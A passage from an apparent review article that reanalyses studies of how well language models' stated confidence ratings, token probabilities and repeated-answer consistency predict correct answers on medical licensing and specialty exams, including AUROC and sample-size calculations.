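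The test also produces a P value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the ratings had nothing to do with correctness. Even a small difference can produce a small P value if there are enough answers.

### Neurology and radiology with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In May 2023, Schubert and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,956 questions from a neurology question bank. GPT-4 got 85.0% right, GPT-3.5 got 66.8%, and the average human user of the question bank got 73.8%. On the five-grade scale, GPT-3.5's confidence ratings averaged 4.79 for right answers and 4.69 for wrong ones, while GPT-4's averaged 4.93 and 4.77 (P < 0.001 for both differences).

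GPT-3.5 gave all 650 of its wrong answers a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Their average rating was 4.69, so about 69% of them were rated 5. The same reasoning gives about 79% for its right answers, and the AUROC is 0.55. About 70% of the answers it rated 5 were right, compared with 58% of those it rated 4.

For GPT-4, the published averages and standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.58. They also imply that it expressed doubt, by giving a rating below 5, on only about 160 answers, and that roughly 40% of these were wrong, about three times the 13% error rate for answers it rated 5.

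In *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, Krishna, Bhambra and colleagues (2024) put 150 board-style radiology questions to both models three times. On the third attempt they asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and they counted 8 or more as high confidence. GPT-3.5 rated every answer 8 or higher, including the 59 it got wrong. GPT-4 rated 141 answers 8 or higher, and 27 of those were wrong. Of the nine answers it rated lower, eight were wrong.

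The abstract gives a P value of 0.89 for the comparison between GPT-3.5, which was highly confident in 100% of its errors, and GPT-4, which was highly confident in 77%. That value can't be right for these counts, because Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives about 0.0002.

*ChatGPT does well on board-style exam but shows poor repeatability*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the researchers' advice that radiologists should disregard the confidence ChatGPT communicates. This is reasonable for the high ratings, since 81% of the answers that GPT-4 rated 8 or higher were right, hardly more than the 77% for the whole test. But eight of the nine answers with lower ratings were wrong, so a radiologist could have found eight of the 35 errors by checking only those nine answers.

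A high rating also did not mean that GPT-4 would keep its answer. When Krishna and colleagues told it that its choice was incorrect and asked for a different option, it switched on 146 of the 150 questions. GPT-3.5, which had rated all its answers 8 or higher, switched on 107. Some of these switches may reflect instruction-following rather than low confidence, since the prompt asked for a different option.

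*Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* covers 541 questions from a non-English exam, Germany's spring 2023 medical board exam. Here too, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally gave high confidence ratings to both right and wrong answers.

### The Chinese nurse licensing exam

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, tested four systems on 237 questions from China's 2024 nurse licensing exam. DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro are single models. The fourth system, Sider Fusion, is a browser tool that passes each question to one of several models, so its ratings may come from different models. Each system explained every option, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers again counted ratings of 8 or more as high confidence.

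| System | Accuracy | Right answers rated 8+ | Wrong answers rated 8+ | P value | AUROC at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86.5% | 204 of 205 | 30 of 32 | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 199 of 202 | 33 of 35 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 165 of 166 | 67 of 71 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Sider Fusion | 63.7% | 146 of 151 | 76 of 86 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

A significant P value in Xu and colleagues' study means that a system gave high ratings more often to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which is what a user would want. The study established this for three systems but not for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues interpret these results backwards. They cite the three significant results as evidence of poor calibration and treat DeepSeek's non-significant result as a strength, which they attribute to its training on Chinese medical texts.

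The difference between DeepSeek and Gemini is also tiny. Gemini's P value of 0.049 depends on three answers that Gemini rated below 8, two of which were wrong. If it had rated one of the wrong answers an 8, the P value would have been 0.25.

Xu and colleagues count every wrong answer rated 8 or higher as overconfident, and call a model "frequently overconfident" if more than 10% of its errors are rated that high. All four systems meet this definition, with 88% to 94% of their errors rated 8 or higher. But if an 8 means an 80% chance of being right, some answers rated 8 should be wrong. About 86% of DeepSeek's highly rated answers and 87% of Gemini's were right, so their high ratings were not obviously too high. Only 71% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Sider Fusion's were right, so the case for calling those two overconfident is stronger.

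Whether a system kept its answer when challenged separated right from wrong answers better than its confidence rating did. After each answer, the researchers told the system it was wrong and asked it to try again. Gemini kept 149 of its 205 right answers but only 13 of its 32 wrong ones. Treating a kept answer as a high rating gives an AUROC of 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.64 and 0.66 for the other three systems. The comparison slightly understates how well the ratings perform, because a single cut-off at 8 ignores any difference between an 8 and a 10.

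### Polish specialty exams

A group based mainly in Opole tested OpenAI's and Google's models on several Polish specialty exams, always in Polish and with the same confidence scale from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The results varied widely, even for the same model.

Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* that GPT-4o answered 88 of 120 questions correctly on the vascular surgery exam. It rated its confidence as 5 on 117 answers and 4 on the other three. They report a Mann-Whitney U of 1,336, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53, and conclude that the ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. They give the P value only as "p > 0.001", which leaves almost any value possible. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.17.

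GPT-5 did somewhat better on the spring 2025 exam in child and adolescent psychiatry. In *Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results*, Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues (2025) report that it answered 97 of 120 questions correctly and gave those answers significantly higher confidence ratings (P = 0.012). They suggest that the ratings could serve as an additional measure of reliability. However, GPT-5 rated only six answers below 5, the top rating, and four of those six were wrong. If it had given two of those four errors a 5, the difference would not have been significant (P = 0.17). The AUROC is low (0.58) because GPT-5 gave the other 19 errors the top rating.

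In both articles, the printed list of answers contains one more error than the text reports, 33 instead of 32 for vascular surgery and 24 instead of 23 for psychiatry. This difference hardly changes the AUROCs.

The best result came from the spring 2024 exam in balneology and physical medicine, a specialty that includes treatment with mineral water and mud. GPT-5 scored 70.3%, as Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues report in *Performance of the ChatGPT-5 Language Model in Solving a Specialty Examination* (2025). This time it used the rating 4 often enough to be useful:

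| GPT-5's rating | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 19 | 77% |
| 4 | 21 | 16 | 57% |

The P value is 0.029 and the AUROC is 0.60. Rechecking the 37 answers rated 4 would have found 16 of the 35 errors, compared with about 11 for 37 answers chosen at random.

The printed list of answers makes this result look weaker. GPT-5 gave no 4s on the first 17 questions, then rated 18 of the next 26 valid questions 4. It got only half of those 26 right, and the share was the same for answers rated 4 as for those rated 5. The ratings may have reflected the difficulty of this stretch of the exam, but not which answers in it were wrong. If GPT-5 answered all the questions in one chat, an early 4 may also have made further 4s more likely. Both explanations are guesses, since the run was picked out after seeing the data, but the clustering matters because the significance test assumes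 that each rating is independent of its neighbours.

On the diabetology exam, GPT-5's confidence ratings did not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5*, report that its ratings averaged exactly 5, the maximum, across 117 questions, so it must have given a 5 to every answer, including the 25 it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 made 37 errors and averaged 4.957, which means that at most five of its answers can have been rated below 5. Even if all five had been errors, its AUROC would have been only 0.57.

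GPT-5 gave a confidence rating of 4 to nearly a third of its answers on one Polish exam and to none on another, although the scale and language were the same and the instructions were similar. The diabetology questions were all asked in one continuous chat, which may have contributed to the difference. One exam is not enough to tell how a model uses a rating scale.

### GPT-5 on newly written neurology questions

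Almomani and colleagues tested eight models on 107 questions newly written by neurologists, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Sixteen neurology residents averaged 64.9% on the same questions. The researchers calculated a rank correlation between each model's confidence ratings and the correctness of its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.1% | −0.09 | 0.40 |
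| GPT-4o | 81.3% | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77.6% | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 68.2% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude | 56.1% | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| Bard | 54.2% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Gemini (first version) | 39.3% | 0.18 | 0.06 |

None of the correlations is significant, and their average is about 0.01. The three most accurate models all have negative correlations, meaning they gave slightly higher ratings to wrong answers. GPT-5's correlation of −0.09 corresponds to an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.50, depending on how many of its ratings were tied.

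On the Polish exams, by contrast, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and correctness was 0.20 in balneology and 0.28 in child psychiatry. It was also 0.28 on the gastroenterology exam that Jaworski and colleagues used.

### Why the reports disagree

The table lists the reports in order of publication, with AUROCs calculated from the published figures. The AUROCs for radiology and nursing use only the cut-off at 8.

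| Exam | Questions | Models | Scale | Accuracy | Published result | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology question bank (2023) | 1,956 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1–5 | 67%, 85% | Right answers rated higher, P < 0.001 for both | 0.55, 0.58 |
| Radiology, board-style (2024) | 150 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1–10 | 61%, 77% | 100% and 77% of errors rated 8+ | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Polish child psychiatry (2025) | 120 | GPT-5 | 1–5 | 81% | Right answers rated higher, P = 0.012 | 0.58 |
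| Polish vascular surgery (2025) | 120 | GPT-4o | 1–5 | 73% | No significant difference | 0.53 |
| Chinese nurse licensing (2025) | 237 | Four systems | 1–10 | 64–87% | 88–94% of errors rated 8+ | 0.52–0.54 |
| Polish balneology (2025) | 118 | GPT-5 | 1–5 | 70% | Right answers rated higher, P = 0.029 | 0.60 |
| Neurology, newly written (2026) | 107 | Eight models | 1–5 | 39–84% | No significant correlation | 0.43–0.50 for GPT-5 |
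| Polish diabetology (2026) | 117 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 | 1–5 | 79%, 68% | Average ratings of 5 and 4.957 | 0.50, at most 0.57 |

The studies' AUROCs differ less than their published conclusions suggest. No AUROC is above 0.61, and most are slightly above 0.5. Much of the apparent conflict comes from classifying such small effects as significant or non-significant.

GPT-4's results on neurology questions show most clearly how the number of questions affects statistical significance. The averages from 2023 imply a correlation of about 0.2 between its confidence ratings and correctness, and Almomani and colleagues later found 0.18 with almost the same prompt. Only the earlier result was highly significant, mainly because that study had 18 times as many questions. Similarly, GPT-3.5's difference of 0.10 points in 2023 would have had a P value of about 0.2 on a 120-question exam.

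Large samples can also make a negligible difference statistically significant. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which used heart tracings rather than exam questions, reports that Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. That difference is statistically significant (P = 0.038) but too small for a doctor to use.

The opposite problem, missing a useful difference, is more common in single-exam reports because they include few wrong answers. GPT-5 made 17 errors on the 107 neurology questions. For an AUROC near 0.6, Hanley and McNeil's standard formula then gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so a model whose true AUROC was 0.6 could easily have scored 0.5 or 0.7. Reducing the margin to 0.05 at the same accuracy would take more than 800 questions. The formula assumes that the confidence ratings are well spread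 out. When nearly all of them are identical, the AUROC can't move far from 0.5 and the margin is smaller.

More accurate models give fewer wrong answers, which makes estimates of AUROC less precise. In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, ChatGPT and Gemini each got 78 of 83 sample questions right from the British specialty exam in neurology. With only five wrong answers, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.6 would be 0.24. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) combined four Spanish exams for entry to specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, and asked for a certainty from 1 to 100. Their best result, from a panel of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models, had only 44 wrong answers on 839 valid questions, for a margin of about 0.08. GPT-5 got about 180 of Boie and colleagues' 2,000 questions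 wrong, enough to narrow the margin to 0.04.

Small samples don't fully explain GPT-5's different results in neurology and on the Polish exams. The 95% interval for its correlation is about −0.27 to 0.10 in neurology and 0.10 to 0.43 in child psychiatry. A rough test of the difference gives a P value of about 0.005. This probably overstates the evidence, since the psychiatry correlation depends on six ratings and the two results were chosen for comparison because they conflict. Still, there may well be a real difference.

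Several features of the tests could have caused it. Almomani and colleagues opened a new chat for each question and asked in English for the answer, explanation and rating in a single reply. The Opole researchers worked in Polish and asked for the rating after each answer. The balneology questions and answers could also have been in GPT-5's training data, because CEM publishes its exams and this one took place more than a year before the model's release. If the model had memorised some of the answers, it would be confident and right on those questions, which would raise its AUROC even if it could not judge how likely it was to be right on unfamiliar ones. The psychiatry exam took place only a few months before GPT-5's release, so memorisation is less likely there.

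### Ratings crowded at the top

When a model gives nearly every answer the top rating, giving lower ratings only to wrong answers barely raises its AUROC. GPT-4o rated only three of its vascular surgery answers below 5. If all three had been wrong, its AUROC would still have been only 0.55, because the other 29 errors would have had the same rating as the right answers.

The few lower ratings were informative, however. The next table counts them for every model with enough published data. It uses the cut-off at 8 on ten-point scales and counts any rating below 5 on five-point scales.

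| Exam and model | Answers with lower ratings | Wrong among them | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, GPT-4 | 9 | 8 (89%) | 19% |
| Nursing, GPT-4o | 5 | 4 (80%) | 29% |
| Nursing, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3 | 2 (67%) | 13% |
| Nursing, Sider Fusion | 15 | 10 (67%) | 34% |
| Nursing, DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 14% |
| Vascular surgery, GPT-4o | 3 | 2 (67%) | 26% |
| Child psychiatry, GPT-5 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 17% |
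| Balneology, GPT-5 | 37 | 16 (43%) | 23% |

In all eight rows, lower-rated answers were wrong more often than the rest, even where the original researchers found no significant difference. Overall, 48 of the 83 lower-rated answers (58%) were wrong, compared with 22% of the others. The rows are not fully independent, since four come from the same nursing questions, and each count is small.

The models in the table also gave a lower rating to only 48 of their 349 errors, or 14%. The table leaves out GPT-3.5 in radiology and GPT-5 in diabetology, which made 84 errors between them and never gave a lower rating. A low rating on these exams was therefore a good reason to recheck an answer, but a high rating was little reason to skip the check.

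### Mistakes in the answer key

All these calculations assume the official answer key is right. If the key is wrong and the model gives the correct answer with high confidence, the researchers record a confident error.

The five Polish exams with published confidence ratings (gastroenterology, vascular surgery, child psychiatry, balneology and diabetology) had 600 questions in total. Examiners withdrew seven as faulty, including the two gastroenterology questions that counted as errors for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The Opole group left the other five out of its analysis.

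Other test sets have less protection against flawed questions and answer keys. Schubert and colleagues note that Canada's Royal College drops exam questions that prove too difficult or fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and that their own questions did not go through this step. Xu and colleagues took the nursing questions from Baidu Wenku, a document-sharing site, so their answer key is less certain than one that came directly from the examiners.

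Questions that every model misses are worth checking for faults. All four systems in the nursing study got the same 14 questions wrong, out of 32 errors in total for Gemini and 35 for DeepSeek. Some of these questions may just be hard. But García-Hidalgo and colleagues put expert agreement with the official Spanish answers at between 88% and 97%. The experts will have been mistaken in some of those cases, but if even a few percent of the official answers are wrong, they could account for a large share of the errors of a model that scores 95%.

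Faulty answer keys move the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a model has 17 recorded errors and its confidence ratings separate genuine errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.70. If three of the 17 are actually correct answers, with ratings like those of its other correct answers, they contribute 0.5 on average, and the measured AUROC is (14 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.50) / 17, or 0.66. With eight such answers, it falls to 0.61. The effect grows as models improve, because they make fewer genuine errors while the number of faulty keys stays the same.

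## Stated confidence against other signals from the same model

When stated confidence barely tracks correctness, the model may have no usable information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or it may have information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the same model's confidence in other ways on the same questions, mainly by the probability it assigns to its answer letter and by how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Bentegeac and colleagues found that, on US licensing questions, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did in all nine models they tested.

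### Token probability, entropy and sample consistency

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before writing each token, it calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities, as *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

probability of token t = exp(score of t) / Σ exp(score of v), summed over every token v

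To get the token probability of an answer, a researcher has the model put its answer letter in a fixed place in the reply and reads the probability of that letter from the model's programming interface. Suppose the raw scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and every other token has a negligible probability. The softmax formula converts these scores to 83% for A, 11% for B, 4% for C and 2% for D. If the model answers A, the token probability of its answer is 0.83.

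The entropy of the option probabilities uses all four numbers:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over the options

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 when four options have 25% each, so a higher value means less confidence. In the example it is 0.86. Entropy can differ between answers that have the same top probability. An answer at 60% has an entropy of 0.97 if one other option has the remaining 40%, and 1.60 if three other options share it evenly.

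Sample consistency needs only the model's written answers. The researcher asks the same question several times, at a temperature above 0 so that the replies can differ, and counts how many give the most common answer. The researcher can also apply the entropy formula to the counts for each answer.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives three measures of a model's confidence in one reply to a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model answered "appendicitis", written as three tokens with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and 1.00, which average 76%. When asked 15 times, it gave that answer 10 times, a consistency of 67%. Its stated confidence was 60%.

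The token figure depends heavily on how the researcher combines the tokens. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%, which is the model's probability of writing that word at that point, and taking the lowest gives 32%. The counts also depend on which replies the researcher treats as the same answer. Three of the other five replies were "acute gastroenteritis" and two were "viral gastroenteritis", which a doctor might treat as one answer or two. Semantic entropy groups replies by meaning before calculating the entropy, so differences in wording alone do not count as uncertainty. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid both problems because the answer is one letter.

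### Nine models on US licensing questions

Bentegeac and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and six open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Their prompt began "Select the letter corresponding to the correct answer", and the reply could contain only that letter, followed by a confidence rating. The model wrote no reasoning before the letter, so the letter's probability reflects its immediate choice.

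The table gives the AUROC of each signal on the US questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Token probability did better than stated confidence in every row, by 0.14 to 0.26 (P < 0.001 each time). The worst token probability, GPT-3.5's, was as good as the best stated confidence, GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5 stated confidence above 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its ratings, but its token probabilities still contained some information about its errors.

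The published figures vary slightly within the article, but not enough to affect the comparison. The abstract gives a range of 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence, while the results section gives 0.51 to 0.70. Both put the lowest AUROC for token probability at 0.71, but the article's table has 0.70 for GPT-3.5. The number of questions is 2,522 in some places and 2,487 in others, which may explain the differences.

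For GPT-4o, the article also gives the share of right and wrong answers on each side of the cut-off that best separated them. Given the model's 89% accuracy, these shares imply that someone who rechecked every answer below the token probability cut-off would review 28% of the answers and find 87% of the errors. With the stated confidence cut-off, they would review 38% of the answers and find 74% of the errors. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same answers they used to evaluate it, so both results look a little better than they would on new questions.

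GPT-4o's stated confidence also had a higher AUROC here than the value of about 0.6 in the comparisons described earlier. One possible reason is that the model had memorised answers, since the questions come from MedQA, which has been public since 2020. Memorisation could also have inflated the results for token probability, and the study has no newly written questions to rule this out.

Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on 2,797 Indian, 3,413 mainland Chinese, 2,808 Taiwanese and 1,079 French exam questions. Token probability again tracked correctness better than stated confidence did. Its lowest AUROCs were 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, both small models, on the mainland Chinese questions. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on little Chinese text. In the US results, too, both signals worked better in the more accurate models. A model that does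 poorly on a subject may therefore also contain little information about which of its answers are wrong.

Token probability predicted correctness about equally well on the basic science questions of Step 1 and the clinical questions of Steps 2 and 3. The printed figures for this comparison contain an error. GPT-4's AUROC on Step 1 is given as 0.80, which is outside its confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85. The three numbers are probably in the wrong order, since an AUROC of 0.82 with an interval of 0.80 to 0.85 would match GPT-4's overall result. The same correction works for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70b.

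Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1-8b, but did not significantly change it for the other models.

Entropy predicted correctness no better than the probability of the chosen letter. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. This is unsurprising because these models usually put nearly all the probability on one option, so how the rest is distributed makes little difference. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, did worse (0.77 for Llama 3.1-70b, compared with 0.84 for the letter's probability). Most of those tokens were fixed template words, which carry no information about the medical question.

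### Better ranking, but still too high

Token probabilities were also skewed towards the top of the scale. The typical value ranged from 93% for Phi-3-Medium to 100%, after rounding, for GPT-4. The cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers also rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% fell below it. Only 66% of the answers below the cut-off were right, so anyone who took 99% literally would have trusted it far too much.

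GPT-4o's Brier scores show the same problem. They were 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. Stating 89% for every answer would have scored 0.098, so on this measure token probability was hardly better than a constant, even though its AUROC was 0.87. Gemma 2-9b had the worst Brier score for token probability, 0.35, which is well above the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer.

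Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability had a better Brier score than stated confidence for all nine models, but stated confidence sometimes had lower calibration error in the larger models. Michael and colleagues found that the two signals had similar calibration errors on general questions for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated ones.

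Researchers can correct probabilities that rank answers well but are too high. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax, and choose that number using questions with known answers. Dividing the scores in the earlier example by 2 lowers the probability of A from 83% to 58%, but A remains the most likely option. This kind of correction can do little to improve GPT-3.5's stated confidence, because the model gives nearly all its answers the same rating, whether they are right or wrong.

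### Asking the same question repeatedly

Token probability is harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. In a 2024 preprint, published in a journal the following year, researchers compared stated confidence, token probability and sample consistency on diagnosis and treatment questions without answer options. They used 418 questions from USMLE Steps 2 and 3, 200 published case reports and 105 cases of their own. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and doctors marked the answers.

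The researchers recorded the average and lowest token probability in each answer. They got the stated confidence by sending the question and answer back to the model and asking for a rating from 0 to 100. For sample consistency, they asked each question 15 times and measured agreement in two ways. GPT-4 counted the answers that matched the most common one, and a separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were.

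Sample consistency was the best of the three signals in six of the eight combinations of model and task.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did best. Each figure for sample consistency comes from the best of several versions, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. The researchers suggest that most signals did worse on treatment questions because several treatments may be partly right while only one is best.

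Measuring agreement between repeated answers by similarity of meaning gave the highest AUROCs but poor calibration, because nearly all the similarity scores were between 0.8 and 1. The share of repeated answers that agreed was better calibrated and, unlike a similarity score, can at least be read as a probability.

In the two newer models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The format probably explains much of the disagreement. In the free-text test, token probability was calculated over several tokens, so an answer could get a low probability just because it could be worded in several ways. Most prompts also had the model write out its reasoning before the answer. The strong results for token probability come from tests where the model answered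 with a single letter and wrote no reasoning first.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) found a similar pattern with long answers to multiple-choice questions. It tested ten open models on 1,810 questions, about half from medical exam collections and the rest from practice material in five other fields, including occupational therapy and clinical psychology. The models explained their answers and included the chosen letter in brackets. The paper calculated token probabilities over the whole explanation. It also asked each question ten times, reordering the options each time, and calculated the entropy of the chosen options.

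The entropy of the repeated answers gave the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration, while most signals from a single answer did poorly on both. The entropy signal's calibration still varied between models. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. Two models trained to reason at length did not consistently give better confidence estimates than the general-purpose ones.

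Asking questions repeatedly also helped when Schubert and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on neurology questions in 2023. They asked each model 100 of the questions fifty times each, and called an answer highly reproducible if the model gave it more than 75% of the time.

| Model | Right, highly reproducible | Right, less reproducible | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66 of 88 (75%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 0.02 |
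| GPT-4 | 78 of 96 (81%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.04 |

The GPT-3.5 counts add up to 101, so at least one is slightly wrong. A bigger limitation is that few answers varied enough to be suspicious. Of GPT-4's 21 errors, 18 were highly reproducible. At this cut-off, the AUROC is about 0.60 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, close to the 0.55 and 0.58 estimated for their stated confidence on the full question bank. The exact share of matching answers would probably have done better than a single cut-off, as in the other studies, but Schubert and colleagues do not report its AUROC.

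Newer models may repeat their answers even more often. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and three other recent models on questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. On questions with one right answer, the models gave the same answer across sessions 92.7% to 94.5% of the time, so checking for changed answers would have flagged only 5% to 7% of these questions. On questions with several right options, consistency fell to between 72% and 84%, partly because two such answers can differ in many more ways.

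A model can also be consistently wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured the confidence of o1, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and other models from the agreement and entropy of repeated answers. On difficult clinical problems, the models had low accuracy but were overconfident by both measures. Sample consistency can show that a model's answers vary, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time because it learned something false or the question is misleading.

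### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning makes the probability of the final letter harder to interpret. Suppose that a model writes reasoning that leads to C in 60% of its attempts at a question and to B in the other 40%. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", the model will write C with a probability of perhaps 99%. That figure describes how well the letter follows from the text before it. The model's probability of answering C to the question is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

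P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

In this example the result is about 60%, which repeated sampling would show but a single token probability would not. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about an answer given a particular line of reasoning. Michael and colleagues had planned a main analysis comparing stated confidence and token probability against correctness. They moved it to an appendix after noticing that the final letter's probability was strongly biased when the answer had already appeared in the reasoning.

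In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested both kinds of model on factual and science questions, not licensing exams. In four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and numerical stated confidence with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. The range for token probability is lower than the one Bentegeac and colleagues found, and the range for stated confidence is almost the same.

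Token probability lost its advantage with reasoning models. Kumaran could compare it with stated confidence in seven combinations of model and question set, using Gemini Flash 3 and Qwen 3, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four. The final-answer probabilities were too close to 1 to separate right answers from wrong ones well. The design may also have favored stated confidence, because the model had its earlier reasoning in context when it rated its answer.

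Kumaran also tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's decision to give or withhold its answer. After a model had answered and rated its confidence, a separate prompt showed the model its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC 0.16 higher. In the models without reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token probability that overlapped with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness (median AUROC 0.69).

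For these models, token probability therefore contained information about errors that the stated number lacked, and the stated number added almost nothing to it. There may not be much more information to find, however. Kumaran trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, just after it answered. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.66, about the same as combining the stated and token signals. A more complex classifier, or one that used another point in the model's processing, might do better.

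For models that reason, some researchers use the probabilities of the whole text instead of just the final letter's. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that this reduced calibration error on mathematics questions for every model and question set it tested, although some of the reductions could be due to chance. The reasoning behind right and wrong answers differed slightly in probability at many points, and these differences added up. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for the average log probability of the whole output, compared with 0.67 for the answer alone, on 4,497 items with five small models.

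Other results are less favourable. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence calculated from token probabilities was above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right, and its calibration got worse as the reasoning progressed. Testoni and Calixto's poor results for whole-text probabilities also came from medical questions, so success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine. A wrong diagnosis may come from fluent reasoning that starts with a mistaken fact, rather than from one improbable step, as can happen in mathematics.

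### Access to the probabilities

Ordinary chat windows show users only text. Token probabilities are available only through a programming interface or by running an open model, and not every provider supplies them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because their providers did not supply them. Michael and colleagues later could not obtain usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models. Kumaran was able to use them from a newer Gemini model, so access can change.

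Sampling can partly substitute for token probabilities. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes approximating GPT-4o's option probabilities by asking ten times at a temperature of 1 and counting the choices. This costs about ten times as much as asking once, and the estimates can only be multiples of 10%. All ten replies will agree about 90% of the time if the model's true probability for its answer is 99%, and about 74% of the time if it is 97%. For GPT-4o on the US licensing questions, token probability worked best with a cut-off above 99%, so ten replies would miss many of the small differences that made token probability useful.

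## Experiments that change how the confidence is asked for or trained

GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63% when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100 points among four options, but was above 80 when Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number. The questions also differed, so a better test of format is to ask about the same questions in several ways. Researchers have also trained models to state their confidence differently. Changing the format or the training can improve calibration just by lowering every rating, but that doesn't make the ratings more useful for finding errors.

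### Early experiments with prompts

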